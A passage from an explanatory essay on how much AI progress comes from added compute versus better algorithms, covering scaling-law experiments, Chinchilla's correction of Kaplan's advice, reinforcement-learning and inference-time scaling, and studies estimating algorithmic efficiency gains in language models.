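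The software figure has independent support. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, with hardware held fixed, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 integer programming problems, a total speedup of about 700,000 times. The factor of 50 that Koch and colleagues found over roughly two decades means a doubling only every three and a half years. The two studies cover different periods, and Koch and colleagues left out the problems that the old solvers could not finish, where software had improved most.

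Hardware and algorithms may also help each other less than they used to. New methods for integer programming mostly reduce the number of cases a solver must examine, while recent processors mainly allow it to examine more cases at once. A method that settles a problem without splitting it into cases leaves most of the extra processors idle. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes increasingly effective use of them for linear programs.

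Solvers are an unusually favourable case for software. Among the related fields in the 2020 study of neural networks, integer programming had the fastest measured progress in algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a wider survey in which only 30 to 43 per cent of algorithms improved faster than hardware on inputs of a million items, so in most of the fields it covered, faster machines contributed more than better algorithms, at least for problems of that size.

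## Experiments that keep the method and add compute

For a chess program or a solver, a faster machine allows more search. A language model can also use extra compute in training, which changes what it learns. Researchers measure both effects by keeping the method fixed and varying the compute, which avoids the problem in the chess ratings, where hardware and ideas improved together. These experiments are the best evidence that compute causes improvement under a given method, but they can't show where the method came from. A better score also doesn't always mean a gain in the ability that people want.

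### How a scaling-law experiment works

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a model that always gives the right token a probability of 100 per cent, and about 2 for one that typically gives it 14 per cent.

Researchers fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, to the losses of many models of different sizes and use it to predict the losses of larger ones. At the AI company DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). In one of their experiments, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each.

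Training compute is about C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. With 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 100 billion tokens, while one with 10 billion parameters can train on only 10 billion. The smaller model has too few parameters to use all that text well and the larger one gets too little text, so the loss is lowest at some size in between. Hoffmann and colleagues found this size for each budget and extrapolated the trend to larger budgets.

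They also fitted a formula for the loss itself:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the published numbers and estimated new ones from the data in Hoffmann's charts:

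L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table uses these numbers to show the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, starting from a model with 70 billion parameters and dividing the increase equally between parameters and tokens.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
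| 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7 per cent, and the second by only 0.035. The first increase raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, this small gain makes the larger model's probability for the whole text nearly 10²³ times as high. The part of the loss above the floor of 1.817 falls by about a third with each increase. All three rows are extrapolations, because the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters.

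### Kaplan's advice and its correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, made scaling laws famous two years before Hoffmann's work. The researchers trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew. When they allocated compute optimally, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of compute, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by 11 per cent. They saw no sign of the curve flattening, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

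The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. This supports Sutton's view that design details matter less than scale, but only for variations on the transformer, a design people had invented three years earlier. The number of layers can also matter a great deal for some tasks, such as composing shuffles without a chain of thought, even when it barely changes the average loss.

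Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. For the next two years, companies built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the first row of the table, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test and answered 67.5 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, over 7 points more than Gopher.

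In the corrected formula, Gopher's limited size added 0.050 to its loss and its limited data added 0.132, so it had far too little text for its size. Chinchilla reached a lower loss by using the same compute better, so Hoffmann's correction was an improvement in method.

Kaplan's advice was wrong partly because of the *learning rate*, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for the same length and used losses from partway through to stand for shorter runs. The rate had not yet come down at those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. Most of the models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the error to this, to Kaplan's choice to leave some parameters out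 of the count, and to the lack of a floor like E in the formula for compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake. They estimated the best balance in three ways, two of which gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The third, which used the formula, gave about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to a fitting program that had stopped too early. With the fit corrected, the formula also gives about 20. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The main conclusion held, but two groups with ample resources had both made mistakes in the details of their procedures.

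One such detail is what counts as keeping the method fixed, since the best values for settings such as the learning rate change with the size of the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied how many combinations of settings they tried on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations for each size they saw no scaling law, and with 256 they obtained an accurate one. Once they had tuned the settings well, the way they counted parameters made little difference, although *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* had treated differences in counting as a main cause of the dispute.

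They also found that small models are harder to tune. About 8 per cent of random settings came close to the best possible loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent for one with 134 million. Too little tuning therefore hurts small models most, and an experimenter may credit compute with a gain that better settings would have produced without more compute.

### When the text runs out

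These experiments use extra compute to train larger models on more text. A developer with no new text can only train on the old text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but the gains from more compute shrink quickly after that.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extend Hoffmann's formula to this case:

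L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. T counts every example the model sees, including repeats, while D counts only distinct ones. The first two parts of h shrink as the model grows and trains for longer. The third part grows with model size, because a large model can memorise its examples without learning what they have in common, and only more data reduces it. So a fixed amount of data has a best model size, and the loss rises again in larger models, even with unlimited compute. When Bryant and Liu trained networks to recognise 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best network had only about 250,000 parameters. Their formula predicted runs they had kept out of the fit better than every rival did in 16 of 18 tests.

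Better methods can lower the limit that a fixed amount of data places on a model's loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging the predictions of several separately trained models brought the loss well below what making a single model larger could reach. Combined with other changes to training, this achieved with 200 million tokens what the original method would have needed about a billion to achieve. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the limit also depends on how many examples the model processes before each update, and reaching it can take so many sequential updates that training becomes impractical. More compute still helps when text is scarce, but how much it helps depends on finding better ways to use it.

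### From loss to ability

Users care about how well a language model does tasks rather than about its loss. In tasks with many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, small error rates compound. A model that improves from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy per step goes from completing 11 per cent of ten-step tasks to completing 60 per cent. A gradual improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new ability on one task, while performance on another may not improve at all.

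Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved predictably with scale. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their loss is the same, even if they differ in size or design. Loss is therefore a fair guide to ability within one experiment, but a poor one for comparing models trained on different data.

Another approach relates test scores directly to training compute, without using the loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score a developer could expect from a given amount of training compute. They fitted S-shaped curves, which level off as compute grows. For 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimated a score of 83 per cent on a test of following instructions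 and 54 per cent on the hardest competition problems in the MATH test. These estimates are useful for planning, but the models came from many developers and differed in method, so the curves do not isolate the effect of compute.

### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on measuring how this depends on compute. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, with

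R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share before this training and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings the model to 91 per cent of the total gain, and a hundred times brings it to 99 per cent, so the second tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The curve's ceiling depended on the training recipe. Calculating the last layer of the network with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so if the fitted curves are right, no amount of compute could have made up for the lower precision. Some recipes that did best with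 little compute fell behind with a lot of it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Companies describe their own results more optimistically. Meta claims "smooth, predictable gains" for Muse Spark, released in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and shows scores rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a method designed to produce such gains over many thousands of steps. These claims are compatible with Khatri's curve, because the middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic scale, and a score that cannot exceed 100 per cent must eventually level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive both the straight line and the S-curve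 as approximations to the same process. They found that the early part of a run predicted the rest better for some training problems and test subjects than for others.

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. They compared the share of problems models solved in one attempt, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, before and after training. Training usually raised the first share and lowered the second, especially in mathematics. This can happen when training favours the approach that works on most problems and suppresses another that a few problems need. The original model might solve one of those few problems once in a hundred attempts, and so almost certainly at least once in 1,024, while the trained model never solves it.

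On BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. In a separate comparison, the trained model used an average of 2.7 approaches per problem, down from 3.2 for the original model, but 13 per cent of its answers took an approach that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same problem. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model never uses that approach. The training lasted only 200 steps, compared with 7,400 in Khatri's longest run, so these results don't settle what much longer training would do.

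### Training against search in Hex

A developer can also give a trained model more compute for each answer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones compared this with using more compute for training in the game of Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. He trained many AlphaZero-type programs with different amounts of compute on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The programs gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute until they approached perfect play. Each extra row on the board raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found similar regularities in how the best model size and training settings change with compute.

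Jones also varied how long the trained programs searched before each move. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until it was hardly searching at all. Which option uses less compute in total depends on how often people use the program. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and the search takes 15 units per game. Ten times the training takes another 9,000 units and saves 14 per game, so it reduces total compute after 643 games.

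Language-model developers make the same calculation. Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model takes less compute to run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* notes that companies therefore usually train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends.

### Repeated sampling and longer reasoning

The simplest way to spend more compute on an answer is to ask for it many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability

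1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, a hundred independent attempts give it a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). One model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with 250. Software tests can identify a working fix, but most problems have no such check. On competition mathematics, a small model's chance of producing at least one correct answer rose from 83 per cent with a hundred attempts to 98 per cent with ten thousand, but standard ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, improved the final score by less than one percentage point.

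In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute it used for each answer. It scored 74 per cent with one answer per problem, 83 per cent with a vote among 64 answers, and 93 per cent with a learned scoring program to choose among 1,000. Three months later, an early version of its successor, o3, scored 75.7 per cent on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase.

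Extra inference compute can't always replace a better model. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in August 2024 that a small model with more inference compute could outperform one 14 times larger on easy and moderately hard mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, the small model almost never found the answer, and using the compute for training worked better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that longer reasoning had brought particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science.

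### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, models become less accurate as they reason for longer. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions that included irrelevant details. In one question, models had to count the fruits held by a person with an apple and an orange, and were also given a probability that the fruits were particular varieties. Some models were more likely to try to use the probability when they reasoned for longer.

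Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested whether models can work out what people in a story believe, including what one person thinks another person thinks. On HiToM, the most complex of three tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. On the other two tests, the setting made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1 per cent on HiToM in its reasoning mode, but 70.6 per cent when Gong and colleagues stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

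The test setup may explain part of this effect. Where possible, the models' output was limited to 2,048 tokens, about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 were most common at that length. Some models may have run out of space before they could answer, in which case making them stop early would help. The results for o3 are harder to dismiss because they compare settings of the same model on the same questions, but the limit could have affected o3's highest settings too.

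Theory also gives reasons to expect a best length. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat each step of reasoning as a choice among m options, with a chance of error proportional to m^(2/d), where d measures the input's complexity. Suppose d is 4, so that the chance of error grows with the square root of m, and the task is to find one answer among 10,000.

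| How the model reaches the answer | Total error, in relative units |
|---|---|
| one choice among 10,000 | 100 |
| two choices among 100 | 20 |
| four choices among 10 | 12.6 |
| fourteen choices between 2 | 19.8 |

Splitting the problem helps at first because each choice becomes much easier. After a certain point the steps hardly get easier, and each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If there are only four possible answers, the best plan is to choose directly. The calculation adds up the errors of all the steps, so it doesn't allow for a model that notices a mistake and goes back to correct it. It is best suited to questions where extra reasoning only splits the work into smaller steps, and less suited to hard proofs where the model uses the extra tokens to check its steps.

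### Ord's objection

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the usual charts make these gains look better than they are. Their compute axis is normally logarithmic, so steady progress along it requires exponentially growing compute. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also notes that with such small exponents, modest reductions in loss require many times more compute.

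The figure of a million depends on Kaplan's formula, which sets no minimum loss. In the version by Besiroglu and colleagues, the minimum is 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.97. Halving the part above the minimum takes about 50 times the compute. Both formulas support Ord's main point that equal improvements take more and more compute.

He makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimated that a tenfold increase in compute for this training raised the score only about half as much as a tenfold increase in compute per answer. Developers could still scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first, because it was a small part of total training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its earlier training. Multiplying that by ten raises the total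 by only a third, but multiplying it by ten again multiplies the total by about three and a half. Developers have to pay for extra compute per answer, by contrast, every time the model answers a question.

Exponential costs are easier to bear if prices also fall exponentially. In December 2024, the version of o3 that scored about 88 per cent on ARC-AGI cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. A year later, the organisation behind the test reported 90.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle, nearly 400 times cheaper. But most of this fall came from better models and methods. If chips improve by 30 per cent a year in computation per dollar, as Epoch AI has estimated, the price of the same computation falls tenfold in about nine years. The reply to Ord therefore depends on new ideas as well as cheaper hardware.

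The value of an answer can also jump when its quality passes a threshold. A program that almost works may be useless until one more correction makes it worth thousands of dollars, so a small gain in accuracy can justify a large increase in cost. Extra compute is also worth more when good answers are easy to recognise. A mathematician whose proofs a computer can check might pay for a million attempts, because only one has to succeed. A company that answers customers' questions would gain much less from the same compute, because it has to choose one reply and can rarely check which is best.

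## Language models: the shares of compute and of algorithms

Researchers express improvements in training methods in terms of compute so that they can compare them with increases in compute itself. Suppose an old training method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new one needs only 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 4, because the old method needs four times as much compute to reach the same loss. *Algorithmic progress* is the growth of such gains over time.

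The efficiency gain from a new training method can depend on the amount of compute used. If the old method takes 10²² FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one takes 10²¹, the gain at that loss is a factor of 10. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore define the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as a function f(C), such that training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old one on C FLOP. Most earlier estimates assumed that f is constant.

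### Estimates from past models

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the least compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. The figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. Its designers trained it for 90 passes through the photographs, but it had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

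Anson Ho and colleagues collected over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 for *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from Hoffmann's formula for the loss and multiplied the numbers of parameters and training tokens by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. This treats a later model as if it had more parameters and training text than it did. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

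By Gundlach's count, this amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about ten-millionfold. On the logarithmic scale used for solvers, compute supplied 62 per cent of the combined growth. With a halving time of 14 months, the gain would be only about 300-fold and compute's share would be 74 per cent. With a halving time of 5 months, the gain would be about 9-million-fold and compute's share would be 50 per cent.

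These ranges leave out a possible bias in the data. The formula gives every laboratory the same efficiency in a given year, although some have better methods than others. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that a laboratory's methods also affect how much text it chooses to use. A laboratory with an unusually good method may beat its rivals with little text and see no reason to add more. Its model then has a good score and a small dataset, which makes text look less useful than it is. Since models did improve as datasets grew, the fit attributes more of the improvement to the passage of time, and so to algorithms.

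The opposite error is just as possible. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most text, some of the gains from their methods will be attributed to the text. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 93 per cent or 16.5 per cent, depending on the direction of the correlation.

One piece of evidence suggests the estimate was too high. The exponent for the amount of text is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, but it was about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it may be about nine times too high. Applied to the whole gain, this correction would reduce 22,000 to about 3 and raise compute's share to 94 per cent. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho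 and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. Still, the size of the possible correction shows that the historical fit can establish little by itself.

One way to reduce the problem is to measure the effect of compute on models that share a method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

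capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and measured how fast b rose among the best models of all developers. If b rises by Δb in a year, the yearly gain is e^(Δb/k). With their average values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, it comes to about 6.

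| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A small k means that extra compute raises capability only a little, so it takes much more compute to match the same rise in b. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also say that their method assumes the same gain at every scale, because it keeps k fixed while b rises, and that they had too little data to test this assumption.

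Another common approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Ho gives this example, reviews published estimates with error ranges running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, including training after the initial run, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

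He also questions what such a figure means. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Both are transformers, and the visible differences between them do not look large enough to explain such a gain.

### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from methods that everyone shares and from methods that belong to one company. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Their regression equation is

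ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 per cent. Releases are divided into three periods, the first a year long and the other two nine months each. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, and the developer term is the same for all of a company's models. The last term is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 30 per cent to about 49 per cent.

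The study contains three results that seem hard to reconcile:

- Differences in compute explain only 32 per cent of the variation in scores among all 809 models.
- Compute accounts for 77 per cent of the score of the best model in the first period and 88 per cent of the score of the best in the last.
- The compute that a major developer needs for a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold.

The 32 per cent is low partly because of the makeup of the sample. Among the models from the main public leaderboard, 770 derive from only 211 base models, which other people had adapted. Adapted versions of one base model get nearly the same compute figure, so compute can't explain why one version scores higher than another. The best models of the two periods differ in compute by a factor of about 5,000, so compute can explain much more of the difference between them.

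The 50-fold fall comes from a different comparison, between the smallest models that reach a given score. Because the score hardly changes, any improvement in method appears as a reduction in compute. The table gives Mertens and colleagues' breakdown of both comparisons, in log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
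| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of the developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributed the same amount in both columns. It looks small next to a 5,000-fold increase in compute and large when compute falls. The three results are therefore consistent, but none of them alone is enough to determine what share of progress comes from compute.

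The frontier result depends on some uncertain numbers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the study takes its figures for large proprietary models from a website that estimates them. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. The result also depends on β, which was only 0.47 among the larger models of major developers. At that value, the 5,000-fold increase in compute contributes 1.7 of the 2.5. Compute is still the largest item in either case, and it remained so when the researchers left out all the models with estimates from that website. But the evidence fits a compute share of two thirds about as well as it fits compute accounting for the whole total.

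The estimate of shared progress is also weak. In the regression, reaching the same score took about 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first, but all of this gain had appeared by the middle period. When the sample includes only major developers, the gain shrinks to about twofold and is no longer statistically significant.

"Secret sauce" covers several different things. Microsoft's methods appear to be 61 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times. But Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text written by bigger models, and the regression does not count the compute used to train those bigger models. The 50-fold fall leaves out the same kind of compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens, which takes about 10^21.4 FLOP, the figure in the table. Training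 the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had already taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times as much as Flan-UL2 took. The method saves compute for a company that already has a large model and wants a smaller one, but no one could have used it to reach that score from scratch with a fiftieth of the compute.

### Rebuilding older models

Gundlach and colleagues built old and new kinds of models themselves instead of using the historical data. They began with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

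| Modern component | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer, and not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adjusts the size of each training step separately for each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way to mark each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a different calculation inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

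Together, these changes improved efficiency less than the table suggests. The researchers also built an *LSTM*, the leading type of language model before the transformer, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM at this small scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. This is probably because designers choose components to work together, so an old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in the older one. If so, estimates that multiply separate improvements will be too high.

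The experiments left out several innovations that are hard to test on small models. Based on other studies, Gundlach and colleagues allow a factor of 2 for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total is 76, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes to see whether the gap changes with scale. Above an assumed floor of 1.9, the losses followed these curves:

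LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

The larger exponent means the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 above it needed 29 times as much. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Putting the older components back into the transformer barely changed the exponent, so the newer ones give about the same gain at every scale.

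Correcting Kaplan's advice is another gain that depends on scale, because his recommended balance of model size and training text was close to the best one for small compute budgets but far from it for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of the correction from Hoffmann's formula and extended all their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

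| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokens, many small innovations or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the difference.

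### Testing the extrapolation

The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. Reaching 2023 budgets means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter. When the curves kept their measured height at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When only the exponent in the formula changed, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though most of that range is unrealistic because such curves would no longer match the losses in the experiments.

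An earlier version of the work, which Epoch AI reviewed, extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP and gave a total of over 20,000, almost the same as the historical estimate. That agreement now looks like a coincidence.

The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers, but few have published on scaling LSTMs. Lourie and colleagues showed that poor tuning can distort a scaling law, especially in small models. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and checked that one LSTM layer worked better than two at every size, but they accept that a more thorough search might make the LSTM scale better. They also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which could understate the transformer's advantage because it had little chance to use its ability to look far back in a text.

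The figure of 3.7 for correcting Kaplan's advice uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, which Besiroglu and colleagues later found to be wrong. The corrected constants give about 2.4. This would hardly change the total, because the researchers calculated the transformer's gain of 352 by dividing a larger gap by the correction for Kaplan's advice, so a smaller correction means a larger gain.

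Some independent evidence supports the middle of the range. At 2017 budgets, the curves imply that the transformer is about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. The 2024 historical study had attributed a factor of 60 to the same change, and another group estimated 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reported a test at larger scale, near 10²⁰ FLOP, in which a redesigned transformer was 1.34 times as efficient as a standard one. Removing parts of the redesign lowered this to between 1.17 and 1.19. These results are consistent with small gains from changes within the transformer family, but they don't test the gap with LSTMs, and nobody has trained an LSTM with a 2023 budget. The widening gap is well supported within the range of the experiments, but the figure of 3,360 and the exact share of 88 per cent are rough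 guesses.

### Ideas that pay only at scale

If the transformer was worth a factor of about 8 on a small budget and several hundred on a large one, the increase came from spending more on chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. The usual method would then give a rate of algorithmic progress of about 39 per cent a year over those seven years, even though the algorithms did not change after the switch.

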